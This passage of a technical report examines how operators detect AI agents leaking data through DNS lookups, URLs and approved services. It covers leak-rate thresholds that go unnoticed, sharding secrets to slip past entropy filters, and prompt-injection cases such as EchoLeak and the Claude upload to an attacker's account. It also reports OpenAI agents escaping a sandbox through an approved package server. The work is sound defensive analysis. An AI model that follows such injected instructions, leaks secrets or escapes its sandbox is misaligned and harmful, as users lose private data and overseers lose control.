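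To save work, the detector ignores any domain that received lookups for fewer than ten different names in six hours. Ten names of the maximum length, 255 bytes, come to 2,550 bytes in 21,600 seconds, or about 0.12 bytes per second. The detector's supposed limit of 0.11 bytes per second, or about 9.5 kB a day, is therefore only the rate below which it stops looking. Nadler and colleagues did not test a leak that slow. The slowest one they simulated was probably Denis, whose sample name has about 35 characters before the registered domain. At one lookup every 1.5 seconds, that is about 23 bytes per second.

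The study is more informative about entropy. Nadler and colleagues rebuilt an earlier detector that uses only the average entropy of names. In normal traffic, entropy had a standard deviation of 0.54 bits per character. The tunnels shifted the average by about 1.7 bits, which is easy to detect. FrameworkPOS shifted it by 0.10 bits and Denis by only 0.02, so the detector missed both. The comparison is a little rough because the earlier work had not stated a threshold and the researchers had to choose one, but no sensible threshold would catch a shift of 0.02 bits. The Denis name is mostly the letter A repeated, and an entropy filter on web addresses would also have trouble detecting it.

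### Counting distinct text as it leaves

Two of the same researchers later worked with Yarin Ozery on a detector fast enough to run on the resolver itself and block a leak in progress. Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023), in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*, described it in a preprint, and a revised version, *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection*, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2024. The detector adds up the lengths of the distinct names sent to each registered domain:

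$$I_{\text{domain}} = \sum_{\text{distinct } s} |s|$$

Here $s$ is the part of the name before the registered domain and $|s|$ is its length in characters. Looking up api.example.com 500 times adds 3 to the total for example.com. Looking up twenty different names, each with 40 characters before the domain, adds 800. The total resets every two minutes.

Storing every name to check for repeats would take too much memory, so the detector estimates the total with an algorithm called HyperLogLog. It converts each item into a random-looking binary number and notes how many zeros the number starts with. About one number in a thousand starts with ten zeros, so if one has appeared, there have probably been about a thousand different items. A repeated item produces the same number, so it doesn't affect the estimate. To count characters instead of names, the detector enters a 40-character name as 40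 separate items.

It also keeps totals for only about 1,000 domains at a time, and tends to drop those that have received few distinct names. On a public dataset of DNS lookups, it handled 603,000 lookups a second using 1.6 MB of memory, while Paxson and colleagues' compression method handled 9,600 a second using 237 MB.

Length is a crude measure of information, since a long name may be entirely predictable. Ozery and colleagues tried entropy instead and say the results were worse, but they give no figures. Length can overstate how much information a name conveys, but its advantage over entropy is that it can't drop to nearly zero because the name repeats a letter.

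The main test used 5 billion real lookups from about 130,000 machines. The researchers simulated leaks from 1,300 of the machines, each to its own domain, using FrameworkPOS, Denis and a tunnelling tool called Iodine. For each of four accepted false-alarm rates, they set the lowest threshold that stayed within that rate. They measured the rate as the share of harmless machines flagged on a training day. The last two columns below are derived from the two-minute reset.

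| Accepted false-alarm rate | Detectable rate | Distinct text needed for an alert | Most that could leave unnoticed in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 bytes per second | 84 bytes | 60 kB |
| 0.1% | 5 bytes per second | 600 bytes | 432 kB |
| 0.01% | 65 bytes per second | 7.8 kB | 5.6 MB |
| 0.001% | 275 bytes per second | 33 kB | 24 MB |

Even at the most sensitive setting, an agent can leak two 32-byte keys in one two-minute period without being detected. At the least sensitive setting, it could leak a 10 MB customer table in about ten hours. An operator therefore has to report the detectable leak rate together with its false-alarm rate, because either figure alone can look excellent.

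The 4 kB daily limit at the three sites equals 0.05 bytes per second, far below any rate in the table. Much of the difference probably comes from the longer window and from lists of harmless domains that analysts had built over years. Compression seems to matter less. When Ozery and colleagues ran the compression method on their own data at the same four false-alarm rates, its detectable rates were 0.9, 12, 70 and 300 bytes per second.

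The researchers also tested a detector that judges each lookup separately, by features such as length and entropy. At the strictest setting, it still caught 96% of the Iodine leaks but missed every leak from FrameworkPOS and Denis. Their individual lookups are too ordinary to stand out, so detecting them requires counting lookups over time.

### Figures that don't add up

Both versions of the study give a false-alarm rate that is almost certainly a mistake. According to the discussion section, the detector can catch leaks of 0.7 bytes per second while misclassifying under 0.04% of harmless domains. The results for that setting show a rate of about 0.37%, measured in machines rather than domains. The detector flagged 1,734 machines in the Iodine test, of which 1,300 were leaking. The other 434 are about 0.38% of the roughly 115,000 machines in the test, so the higher figure is right. At that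 rate, the detector flags about 70 harmless machines a day.

The results for Denis are harder to explain. At a threshold of 275 bytes per second, the detector reportedly caught 92% of the machines leaking data through Denis. But a DNS name holds at most 255 bytes, so the described rate of one lookup every 1.5 seconds can't carry more than 170 bytes per second. If the simulated names were as short as the sample in the 2017 study, the real rate was about 23 bytes per second, and the 98% detection at a threshold of 65 bytes per second would be impossible too. The simulation may have sent lookups faster than described, or the detector may have added up traffic over a longer period.

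The detection rates at the two stricter false-alarm settings therefore deserve little weight. The detection rates at 0.7 and 5 bytes per second are at least consistent with the simulated traffic, which was faster than both. However, 0.7 bytes per second is only the detector's threshold. As with the 0.11 figure from 2017, nobody tested whether the detector would find a leak at that speed.

A second trial, on unlabelled traffic, gives a better idea of how the detector would perform in daily use. It covered 255 billion lookups from 753 organisations over three weeks in 2023, and the first eight days were for training and preparation. With a threshold of 6 bytes per second, the detector flagged 17 domains in the remaining 13 days. One belonged to a security company that simulates data theft to test its customers' defences, and another to a VPN provider that offers tunnelling over DNS. The other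 15 were false alarms. The compression method found the same two domains with 17 false alarms, and the 2017 method found them with 31.

Fifteen false alarms across 753 organisations is very few, but the trial couldn't measure missed leaks because nobody knew how many leaks there were. This problem affects all of the research. The detectors have found tunnels, tests and simulated malware, but none of the three studies reports catching a confirmed theft in progress. Ozery and colleagues suggest that the organisations in their data were too security-conscious to have many thefts, which may be true, but undetected leaks would produce the same result.

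### Antivirus lookups and the lists that excuse them

Most persistent false alarms come from services that send data through DNS lookups, much as a data thief would. When an antivirus program finds an unfamiliar file, it may compute a fingerprint of the file, put it in a name under the antivirus company's domain and look the name up. The company's server replies with whether the file is known to be dangerous. Spam filters check internet addresses in the same way. These lookups are frequent, and the names are long, random-looking and nearly all different.

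Of the 18 domains that Nadler and colleagues flagged wrongly, 12 belonged to security services. Ozery and colleagues examined ten domains that their detector flagged at a threshold of 250 bytes per second, and security companies ran six of them. In a sense these detections were correct, since data was leaving through DNS. But somebody had installed the software and agreed to it, and nobody can tell that from measuring the lookups.

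Detectors therefore need a list of domains to ignore. Paxson and colleagues let analysts build one by hand. Ozery and colleagues use two automatic lists. The first contains the million most popular domains on the web, according to a public ranking called Tranco. The second contains every domain the detector flags during an initial day in which it blocks nothing. A day is usually long enough, because at 90% of the organisations, more than 90% of the domains seen in eight days had appeared on the first day.

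The lists greatly reduce the number of domains flagged. In one test with a threshold of 10 bytes per second, the detector flagged 41 domains without them. The popularity list cut this to 19, the one-day list to 11, and both together to 4. Three of those four were the real leaks. In another test, with both lists and a threshold of 15 bytes per second, the detector raised about 80 alerts in a week across 753 organisations, or roughly one every two months for each organisation.

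If a leak is already under way on the first day, its domain goes onto the list and stays there. Ozery and colleagues assume that such leaks are rare enough to ignore. An operator could reduce this risk by having someone review the list once, which would take little time if it contains a few dozen domains.

Ignoring popular domains is safer when monitoring DNS than when monitoring web traffic. An attacker would have to control Google's name servers to receive data from lookups under google.com, and Paxson and colleagues note that an organisation would then have much bigger problems. But an attacker may need only an account on a popular website to receive data through it, so a list of popular domains is a much weaker limit on where an agent may send web requests.

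### What a DNS log would show about an agent

AI agents often run code in a sandbox that is supposed to have little or no internet access. If the sandbox blocks web connections but still forwards DNS lookups, code inside it can leak data through them. In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust reported this gap in the code interpreter of Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents. Another security company, Check Point, found the same gap in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, and OpenAI fixed it in February 2026.

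The sandbox resolver's log would record the time of each lookup, the machine that made it and the full name. Whether a leak stands out in this log depends mainly on its size. A name can hold at most 255 bytes, so a 20 kB contract takes at least 79 lookups and a 10 MB customer table at least 39,000. Either would produce a run of long, distinct names under one domain, which all three detectors check for. But a 32-byte key fits into a single lookup, which might be suspicious only because the agent had never contacted the domain before.

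The detectors would need some changes first. A limit per machine makes sense in an office where people keep the same computer for years, but a sandbox may exist for only a few minutes. If every new sandbox counts as a new machine, an agent gets a new allowance each time it starts one. The log should therefore record which customer and agent each sandbox belongs to, and the detector should add up lookups for each customer and agent.

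A company that hosts sandboxes for thousands of customers could also add up the data sent to each domain across all customers, but merged logs are much noisier. In the American internet provider's feed, the compression method flagged about 3,000 domains in the first week and 358 in a typical week after that, even with the looser limit of 10 kB.

A sandbox, however, probably makes fewer DNS lookups than an office network. It has no antivirus program, printers or badly configured laptops, which together caused many of the false alarms in these studies. An agent that analyses spreadsheets may have no reason to look up any outside name. Normal traffic would then be close to zero, and an operator could set a limit far below 4 kB without having to check many false alarms. A coding agent that downloads and runs other people's software would be less predictable. None of the three studies included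 traffic from agents, so these expectations still need testing.

If the looked-up names contain encrypted text, the DNS log shows how much data may have left but not what it was. The log will be incomplete if the agent can reach an outside resolver over an encrypted connection, because those lookups look like ordinary web traffic. Ozery and colleagues repeat the US National Security Agency's advice to block encrypted DNS unless it goes through the organisation's own resolver.

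A sandbox that only runs calculations on uploaded files can work without outside DNS lookups, which an office network rarely can. If the sandbox's resolver doesn't forward any name to the outside, the DNS channel is completely closed, even to a leak of one bit a day. Any attempt to use it then appears in the log as a refused lookup.

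## Does inspecting URLs for random-looking data work?

Inspecting URLs for random-looking data works only partly. A filter can catch a long key sent whole but not the same key sent in short pieces, and it also flags harmless searches and download links. Adding up everything an agent sends to a site during a session can reveal a key sent in pieces, but ordinary URLs contain so much random-looking text that the totals are often high without any leak.

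### Where a web address holds data

The invented address shop.example/orders/7731?user=ana#top consists of, in order, the site's name (shop.example), a path (/orders/7731), a query parameter with a name and a value (user=ana), and a fragment (#top). The browser sends the site everything except the fragment.

For *PURL*, Munir, Lee and colleagues (2023) visited 20,000 of the million most popular websites and collected 44.6 million path pieces, parameters and fragments from the addresses that the pages requested. Path pieces made up 58% and parameters 41%. A filter that checks only parameters, as some do, therefore skips more than half of the places where data could be.

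Some of these requests happen without a click. In 2023, ChatGPT would display an image from any address the model wrote, and a prompt injection could use this to send private data in the query part of the address (Willison, 2023, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*). According to the researcher who reported the problem, Microsoft blocked outside images in Bing Chat in May 2023, and OpenAI added a check on image addresses that December but at first left it out of ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps (Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*).

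Messaging apps create the same risk through link previews. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how Slack and Discord fetch any link that someone posts, to show a title and a picture. Private data in a link that an agent posts can therefore leak before anyone reads the message. The security company PromptArmor reported in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that, in its own tests, the agent OpenClaw was exposed in this way when used through Telegram with the default settings. Switching previews off takes one line in the configuration file.

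In these cases the request usually comes from the user's browser or the messaging company's servers, so it doesn't pass through a filter on the agent's own web traffic. The operator also has to check the links and image addresses in the agent's messages before any software displays them.

### Sending a secret whole or in pieces

In experiments where a small model leaked a secret in 88% of 480 runs, Lan and colleagues also compared two ways of sending it. In half of the runs, the injected instruction was to send the whole secret in one request. In the other half, it was to shard the secret, which means splitting it into pieces (here, four) and sending each in a separate request.

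The researchers placed the instruction in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page either directly or through redirects, and tested both ways of sending the secret. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The run counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Whole secret | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 240 | 240 |
| Runs in which a request reached the collecting server | 238 (99%) | 185 (77%) |
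| Sensitive data in the first request (Leak@1) | 0.967 | 0.263 |
| Sensitive data in the first three requests (Leak@3) | 0.967 | 0.158 |

Sharding made the attack less reliable. Success fell most, from 97% to 60%, when the instruction was in the page's description and the agent fetched the page directly. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instruction competes with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that the model has to keep track of which piece comes next. A more capable model would probably handle both problems better, but it might also be better at ignoring the injection.

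The other two rows are less trustworthy. The paper defines its leakage measure as

$$\text{Leak@}k = \frac{\text{runs with sensitive data in any of the first } k \text{ requests}}{\text{all runs}}$$

A run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. But the published figures fall from 0.263 (63 runs) for Leak@1 to 0.158 (38 runs) for Leak@3. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The researchers may have computed something other than what they defined, such as leaks in the third request alone.

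Even the 73% fall in Leak@1 is hard to interpret. In 122 of the sharded runs, the agent contacted the collecting server but its first request did not count as a leak. The agent may have sent something useless in those runs, or the test for sensitive data may have failed to recognise a piece of the secret. If the test failed, the lower figure partly reflects that weakness. The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrived, but gives no value for it. The attacker got the whole secret in at most 77% of sharded runs, and possibly in far fewer.

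### Testing the filters

Lan and colleagues then tested eight defences 30 times each against the simplest version of the attack, in which the body of the page contains the instruction and a single request carries the whole secret.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send | Runs in which a request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
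| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| List of approved domains | 30 | 0 |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | – |
| All of the above | 0 | – |

Prompts telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages helped somewhat, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. The list of approved domains stopped all 30 attempts because the attacker's domain wasn't on it. This is close to the best case for such a list, because approved sites can also receive or pass on stolen data.

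The rules against suspicious addresses also had an easy test. They block certain domain endings, numeric addresses and paths containing words such as "collect". The attacker's domain had an ordinary ending, but the sample attacks in the paper all use a path called "collect". That path probably triggered the rule, but a real attacker could choose any path.

The keyword filter blocks addresses containing terms such as "api_key", "secret", "token" and "auth". It stopped all seven attempts, but in the other 23 runs the agent never tried to send anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret. That can't explain the runs without an attempt, because an encoded secret that got past the filter would have reached the collecting server, and none did.

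The only secret printed in the paper contains both "SECRET" and "API_KEY", so a keyword filter would find it very easily if the test used it. Real keys rarely contain such words, although the parameter name sometimes does. The keyword list would also flag many ordinary sign-in addresses, and a filter that simply searches for "auth" would flag any address containing "author".

The entropy filter's apparent success doesn't show that it works, because it had nothing to block. The filter is meant to block any parameter value longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0 bits per character. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs without a defence, but in none of the runs with the filter on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when it is being monitored. But the filter as described acts on requests the model has already written, and nothing in the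 description indicates that the model was told about it. A fault in the test software or in how it recorded attempts seems at least as likely.

The paper doesn't name the secret used in the defence tests. If it was the printed one, the filter should have let it through. That secret has 20 characters, of which 14 appear once and two appear three times, so its entropy is

$$14 \times \frac{1}{20}\log_2 20 + 2 \times \frac{3}{20}\log_2 \frac{20}{3} \approx 3.85 \text{ bits per character}$$

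The researchers didn't test any of the filters against a sharded attack, so the abstract's claim that sharding gets past simple data-loss filters is a prediction. It is a safe prediction for entropy filters, for mathematical reasons. The researchers also didn't run the filters on harmless traffic, so the results don't show how often a filter would block legitimate requests.

### Why entropy fails on short strings

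A string of $n$ characters can score at most $\log_2 n$ bits per character, which it reaches when all its characters are different. For 16 characters the limit is exactly 4, so the filter could never flag a value with 16 or fewer characters, even though it checks every value longer than 10.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The nine letters of "edinburgh" are all different, so the word scores 3.17 bits, the maximum for nine characters. Any threshold low enough to catch a nine-character piece of a random key would therefore also flag "edinburgh".

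Even in a long string, entropy per character can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of different characters available. Many systems write keys in hexadecimal, which has only 16 characters (0 to 9 and a to f), so those keys never exceed 4 bits per character. A filter needs a separate, lower threshold for strings made up only of these 16 characters.

The table shows how a threshold of 4.0 treats five strings. The last is an invented search query, "cheap+flights+from+edinburgh+to+zurich+14+march+2027".

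| String | Characters | Bits per character | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of a random key | 4 | 2.00 at most | No |
| Sample secret printed in the paper | 20 | 3.85 | No |
| 256-bit key in hexadecimal | 64 | 4.00 at most | No |
| Random key in letters and digits | 40 | about 4.8 on average | Nearly always |
| Flight search | 52 | 4.33 | Yes |

The flight search scores higher than the secret because it is longer and uses more different characters. An agent that searches the web often sends queries like this. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would let the query through and still catch most 40-character keys, but the filter would then miss every string shorter than 23 characters.

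### Pooling what goes to each site

The remedy for sharding is to judge the requests together. Lan and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. A monitor could pool values in four steps:

1. Group an agent's requests by session and by the registered domain that receives them.
2. Take the path pieces and parameter values from each address.
3. Drop any value that the agent has already sent to that domain in the session.
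4. Combine what is left and compare it with a limit.

If ten requests each contain four characters of a 40-character key, each piece has an entropy of at most 2 bits per character, but the combined text has about 4.8. The monitor doesn't need to put the pieces in order, because entropy doesn't depend on order.

But pooling also raises the entropy of ordinary text. The flight search is in effect nine short values joined together. "Zurich" alone scores 2.58 bits, and the whole query scores 4.33. Once a session contains enough names, dates and search terms, its combined entropy will probably be above 4 whether or not anything has leaked.

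Limiting the total amount of new text therefore makes more sense than limiting its entropy per character. Ozery and colleagues do this for DNS by adding up the lengths of distinct names. Forty characters of a key then add 40 to the total, no matter how many requests carry them.

For web traffic, Borders and Prakash, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, worked out a more precise total in 2008. Their method predicts each request from earlier requests, the pages the server has sent and the rules of the web, and counts only the part it couldn't predict:

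- A standard header, such as the browser's version, counts once and then only when it changes.
- A cookie counts as nothing if it matches the one the server set.
- Following one of $n$ links on the latest page counts as $\log_2 n$ bits, because the only new information is which link the browser chose. With 64 links, that is 6 bits.
- A form counts only where the submitted values differ from the ones already filled in.
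- An address that appeared on no earlier page counts in full, apart from any text it repeats from recent requests to the same server.

The rule for links matters for agents because an agent can send a little information through its choice of addresses, even if each address is harmless and the operator has approved them all. The method counts those choices but not the timing of requests.

Borders and Prakash measured six half-hour browsing sessions with no known leak. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how many 32-byte keys would fit into what remained.

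| Session | Requests | Bytes sent | Bytes not predicted | Keys that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web mail | 508 | 619,661 | 37,218 | 1,163 |
| Sports news | 911 | 1,187,579 | 49,785 | 1,555 |
| News | 547 | 502,208 | 16,582 | 518 |
| Shopping | 1,530 | 913,226 | 26,390 | 824 |
| Social network | 1,175 | 1,404,251 | 15,453 | 482 |
| Blog | 191 | 108,565 | 351 | 10 |

The method removed 94% to 99.7% of the traffic, which makes a leak of a few hundred kilobytes far easier to see. A single key would still be too small to notice in any of the six sessions. The paper reports totals for whole sessions and doesn't split them by destination, which would make each figure smaller.

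Scripts and Flash objects, particularly in advertisements, produced most of the remaining text by building addresses that didn't appear as links on any page. In the web mail session, the median request counted for only 5 bytes but the average was 73, because a few long addresses made up much of the total. No links on the blog came from scripts, so almost everything was predictable.

An agent that mostly follows links from simple pages should resemble the blog, but one that writes its own search queries and calls other companies' services will leave much more text unexplained, because it writes many of its URLs itself.

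### Session identifiers and signed links

Websites now put a lot of random-looking text in URLs for their own purposes. Munir and colleagues found that 73% of the sites they visited used parts of URLs for tracking, often to share cookies, email addresses or details that identify a browser. An average site had about 11 such parts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web-tracking research, also reports that over 70% of sites send user data this way, but it takes the figure from earlier studies.

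This matters mainly for agents that control a full browser, because they run the trackers' scripts and send out the trackers' identifiers. Agents that only download the text of a page do not. An operator could block trackers in the agent's browser, which would reduce false alarms and stop some real disclosures.

Dropping repeated values means that an identifier counts only once if it stays the same throughout a session, but many identifiers change. Munir and colleagues examined parameter values longer than eight characters that were sent to known trackers, and found that almost 80% changed between one visit to a site and the next. They compared separate visits, so the share that changes within a session may be much lower.

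Signed links are harmless but can add even more new text. A storage service creates a signed link to let somebody download a private file for a limited time, and includes a cryptographic signature to prove that the link is genuine. A 256-bit signature is 64 hexadecimal characters long, so an agent that downloads 100 files through such links sends 6,400 characters of new, random-looking text to one domain. This is over 1.5 times the 4 kB limit from the DNS research.

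Borders and Prakash's method can avoid flagging most of these links. When the storage service sends the agent a link, the monitor can record the whole address from that reply, so the method counts only a few bits when the agent follows it. But the monitor has nothing to compare the signature with if the agent's own software generates it.

How a value looks is generally a poor guide to its purpose. An earlier tool called CrumbCruncher searched for tracking identifiers by looking for values that differed between simulated users but stayed the same for each one. Its developers checked the results by hand and found that 36% were false positives. Munir and colleagues instead gave their classifier a record of how each page's scripts, stored data and network requests interacted, and it separated tracking values from functional ones with 98.7% accuracy. Their classifier detects trackers' identifiers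 rather than stolen secrets, but the result suggests that knowing how a value got into an address is more useful than measuring how random it looks.

### False alarms on agents' tool calls

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) tested a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The firewall has 22 patterns for known types of attack and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing "or", which made them resemble an attack on the database.

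We can learn little about URL inspection from this result, because the firewall has no entropy rule. Its only rule for data theft flags more than 5 kB sent to an outside address, so it would miss every key in this section, though another pattern looks for recognisable formats of personal data and access keys. Only two of the 48 attacks in the test involved data theft. Neither pattern caused a false alarm in 500 calls, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would cause about 60 false alarms daily.

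### Scoring messages against the secret itself

If the operator knows which secrets an agent holds, a monitor can check whether outgoing text reveals anything about those secrets. A session identifier shouldn't score highly on this test, even if it looks random.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a prototype monitor for conversations. After each reply, a trained model compares the reply with the real secret and 16 decoys, and estimates which one it fits best. The more closely the reply matches the real secret, by the model's estimate, the higher the score, up to $\log_2 17$, or about 4.1 bits. The monitor adds up the scores and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits. No single reply can reach that threshold, so the prototype relies on other detectors to catch a secret sent all at once.

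The researchers wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with small leaks in four to eight of the turns. The running total caught 90% of these conversations and blocked no harmless ones. Those it missed tended to leak early and then end before the total reached the limit. A search for the secret's text caught none of the 50, and a safety model that judged each reply separately caught 12%.

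The evidence is weak because it comes from only fifty conversations, written by the people who built the detector. The score can also underestimate a leak. The prototype doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, where an agent puts the URL it wants to fetch. Chauhan and Revankar recommend adding this check, but it hasn't been tested.

They also point out that an attacker could reset the total by starting a new conversation. Pooling by session has the same weakness. An operator can carry totals across sessions, but if the total is a simple count of new text, it never resets and every new session identifier and signed link adds to it.

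## How much does an unfamiliar destination reveal?

A monitor that checks where data is going can catch a leak too small to detect by counting bytes, because a single request to a site the agent has never contacted may be enough for an alert. This works well for an agent that does the same job every day but poorly for one that browses the web. It fails if the data leaves through a service the agent already uses.

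### Five measures of novelty

Destination novelty is how new or rare a destination is for one agent, for its organisation or on the web at large. The table compares five ways to measure it.

| What counts as unfamiliar | Data the monitor needs | Agent with a fixed job | Agent that browses freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact by this agent | Every domain the agent has contacted | Rare, so worth checking | Happens all day |
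| Rare across the organisation | Outbound logs for all agents and staff | May flag a supplier that only this agent uses | Clears sites that colleagues visit |
| Recently registered domain | Registration dates | Very rare in normal work | Flags some new businesses and events |
| Low popularity | A public ranking of websites | Flags small suppliers until someone approves them | Flags many small but harmless sites |
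| Address never seen on the public web | An index of public addresses | Flags most calls to private services | Clears articles, flags searches and signed links |

A newly deployed agent has no history, so at first every destination counts as a first contact. The organisation's logs can substitute for that history. Registration dates and popularity can be checked without any history, but an attacker can register a domain months ahead or buy an old one. Only the fifth measure applies to the full address, so a well-known site can pass the first four checks and still fail that one.

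### What one new destination is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much an alert should raise suspicion:

$$\text{odds of a leak after the alert} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{new destination} \mid \text{leak})}{P(\text{new destination} \mid \text{normal request})}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in a million carries a leak, that 80% of leaks go to a domain the agent has never contacted, and that every request to a new domain triggers an alert. An agent with a fixed job sends one normal request in 10,000 to a new domain, so a leak is 8,000 times as likely as a normal request to go to one (0.8 / 0.0001), and about one alert in 125 is a real leak. A browsing agent sends one normal request in five to a new domain, so a leak is only 4 times as likely to go to one, and about one alert in 250,000 is real. If each agent makes 10,000 requests a day, the first triggers about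 one alert a day and the second about 2,000.

The organisation's history helps the browsing agent most. If colleagues have already visited 95% of the domains new to the agent, its alerts fall to 100 a day and the fraction rises to 80, provided attackers' domains are new to the colleagues too. Adding more measures helps less than it may seem to, because they overlap. A domain registered last week is nearly always unpopular too, so multiplying the two fractions would count much of the same evidence twice.

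The formula doesn't depend on the size of the leak, so a 32-byte key sent to a new domain is as suspicious as a whole customer table, unlike under any volume limit. But an alert that arrives after the request is too late to protect the key. To prevent the leak, the monitor has to hold the request and check the destination before the resolver forwards the name, because a DNS lookup alone can carry the key.

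### EchoLeak and the approved Microsoft service

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email and company files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak private data by sending the user a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions hidden in it. Its answer then included an image whose address contained private data, and the user's software tried to load the image without the user clicking anything.

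To prevent this, Microsoft let the software load images only from approved domains, and the attacker's domain wasn't among them. But one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses to make previews. The request went to that service, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

A monitor watching domains would have recorded only a connection to Microsoft, which a Microsoft 365 customer's computers make all day. The attacker's address was still inside the request, because the preview service needed an address to fetch. A monitor that extracted and checked addresses nested inside other addresses could have flagged it.

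Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim published it, and knew of no attack on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of its kind in a product already in use. That claim seems too strong, since Embrace The Red had reported a no-click leak in ChatGPT in 2023.

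Sometimes the customer's logs don't contain the leaking request. ShadowLeak was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a monitor on the user's browser or the company's network could have missed it. Only OpenAI was certain to have a record of the destination.

### Claude and the approved Anthropic address

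In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described a leak that needed no relay. Anthropic had recently given network access to the environment where Claude runs code. By default, code there could reach only a short list of domains, which Anthropic described as package managers (services that supply software components). The list also included the domain of Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access Claude.

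That address serves all of Anthropic's API customers. In the demonstration, a document containing a prompt injection made Claude save the user's latest chat to a file and upload it to the attacker's account, using the attacker's access key. Claude often refused, and the researcher had to rework the injection to make it reliable.

The website agent averages 40 MB a day, and its alert triggers at 55 MB. A single chat would not trigger the alert, but one upload could hold 30 MB, which would bring the total to 70 MB and trigger it.

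Anthropic closed the researcher's report within an hour as out of scope, but acknowledged five days later that it should not have done so. In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated the same kind of leak in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic then added a proxy to Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only the current session's access token, so an upload with anyone else's key now fails. Embrace The Red had proposed a similar fix in October, suggesting that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. According to Forkast, Anthropic itself concluded that approving its API address had meant approving uploads to any Anthropic account.

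### Recording who receives the data

A monitor therefore has to treat the recipient as part of the destination. What identifies the recipient depends on the service:

- for email, the address of everyone who gets a copy
- for cloud storage, the account and the folder or bucket
- for a code-hosting site, the owner and the repository
- for a chat service, the workspace and the channel
- for an API, the account that the access key belongs to

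With these details in the log, the Claude upload shows up as a first contact with an unknown account. The details could also expose the agent in Anthropic's example that relayed a message through a calendar invite, since it may have used a familiar calendar service to invite unfamiliar people.

Encryption hides most of this information from an ordinary firewall, which can usually read only the host name. Occasionally that is enough, as with Amazon's S3 storage service. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sandboxes, points out that domain rules can separate individual S3 buckets because the bucket's name can be part of the host name. In the Claude case, however, only the access key distinguished the attacker's account from the user's, and the key was inside the encrypted request.

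An operator has to decrypt outgoing traffic to read the contents of a request. Cloudflare (2026) added this ability to its sandboxes in April. Each sandbox trusts a certificate created for it alone, and the matching private key stays in a separate process that code in the sandbox can't reach. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which documents a firewall for agents, explains why its developers chose a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic. Decryption might have caught data leaving in the body of a request, but they would have had to install a certificate in the agent's environment. Without decryption, the firewall can't tell two accounts on the same host apart by their keys.

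Decrypted logs are sensitive too, so a monitor can store a fingerprint of each access key instead of the key itself. The fingerprint is enough to recognise an unfamiliar key. Giving the agent no keys is even better. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that adds the key after the request has left the sandbox, and can first check the path, method and headers. Any key the agent tries to send itself is then suspicious.

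Recording the account doesn't help if the attacker can read an account that the agent legitimately uses, like the contractor who reads the agent's status notes in the project tracker. Access can also change after the operator approves a destination, as when someone shares a familiar folder with an outsider. The log would need to record who could read the folder at each upload.

### What an approved service can reach

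An approved list should never include a site where anyone can collect and read incoming requests, because approving such a site is nearly the same as approving every destination. Willison (2026) reports that in November 2025 the default list for the browser in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included one.

Approved services also have their own network connections. GitLab (2026) argues that this hardly matters when a fixed build job uses the list of approved services, but matters a great deal when an agent does, because an agent may look for ways to make a service act for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment without internet access in about half an hour by taking over an approved package server that had access.

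GitLab recommends restricting such a server to the package sources it needs and watching how clients use it. Normal build traffic is repetitive, with short connections, small downloads and few failed requests. A long connection, a large outbound transfer or a run of requests for packages that don't exist would stand out, even though the destination is familiar. The software that enforces an approved list can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes one that the security company AIR reported in Vercel's sandbox in October 2026.

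### Loading only addresses that are already public

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check on the exact address instead of the domain. It works as follows:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records the addresses it finds on the public web.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
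4. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site, or shows the user a warning and lets them decide.

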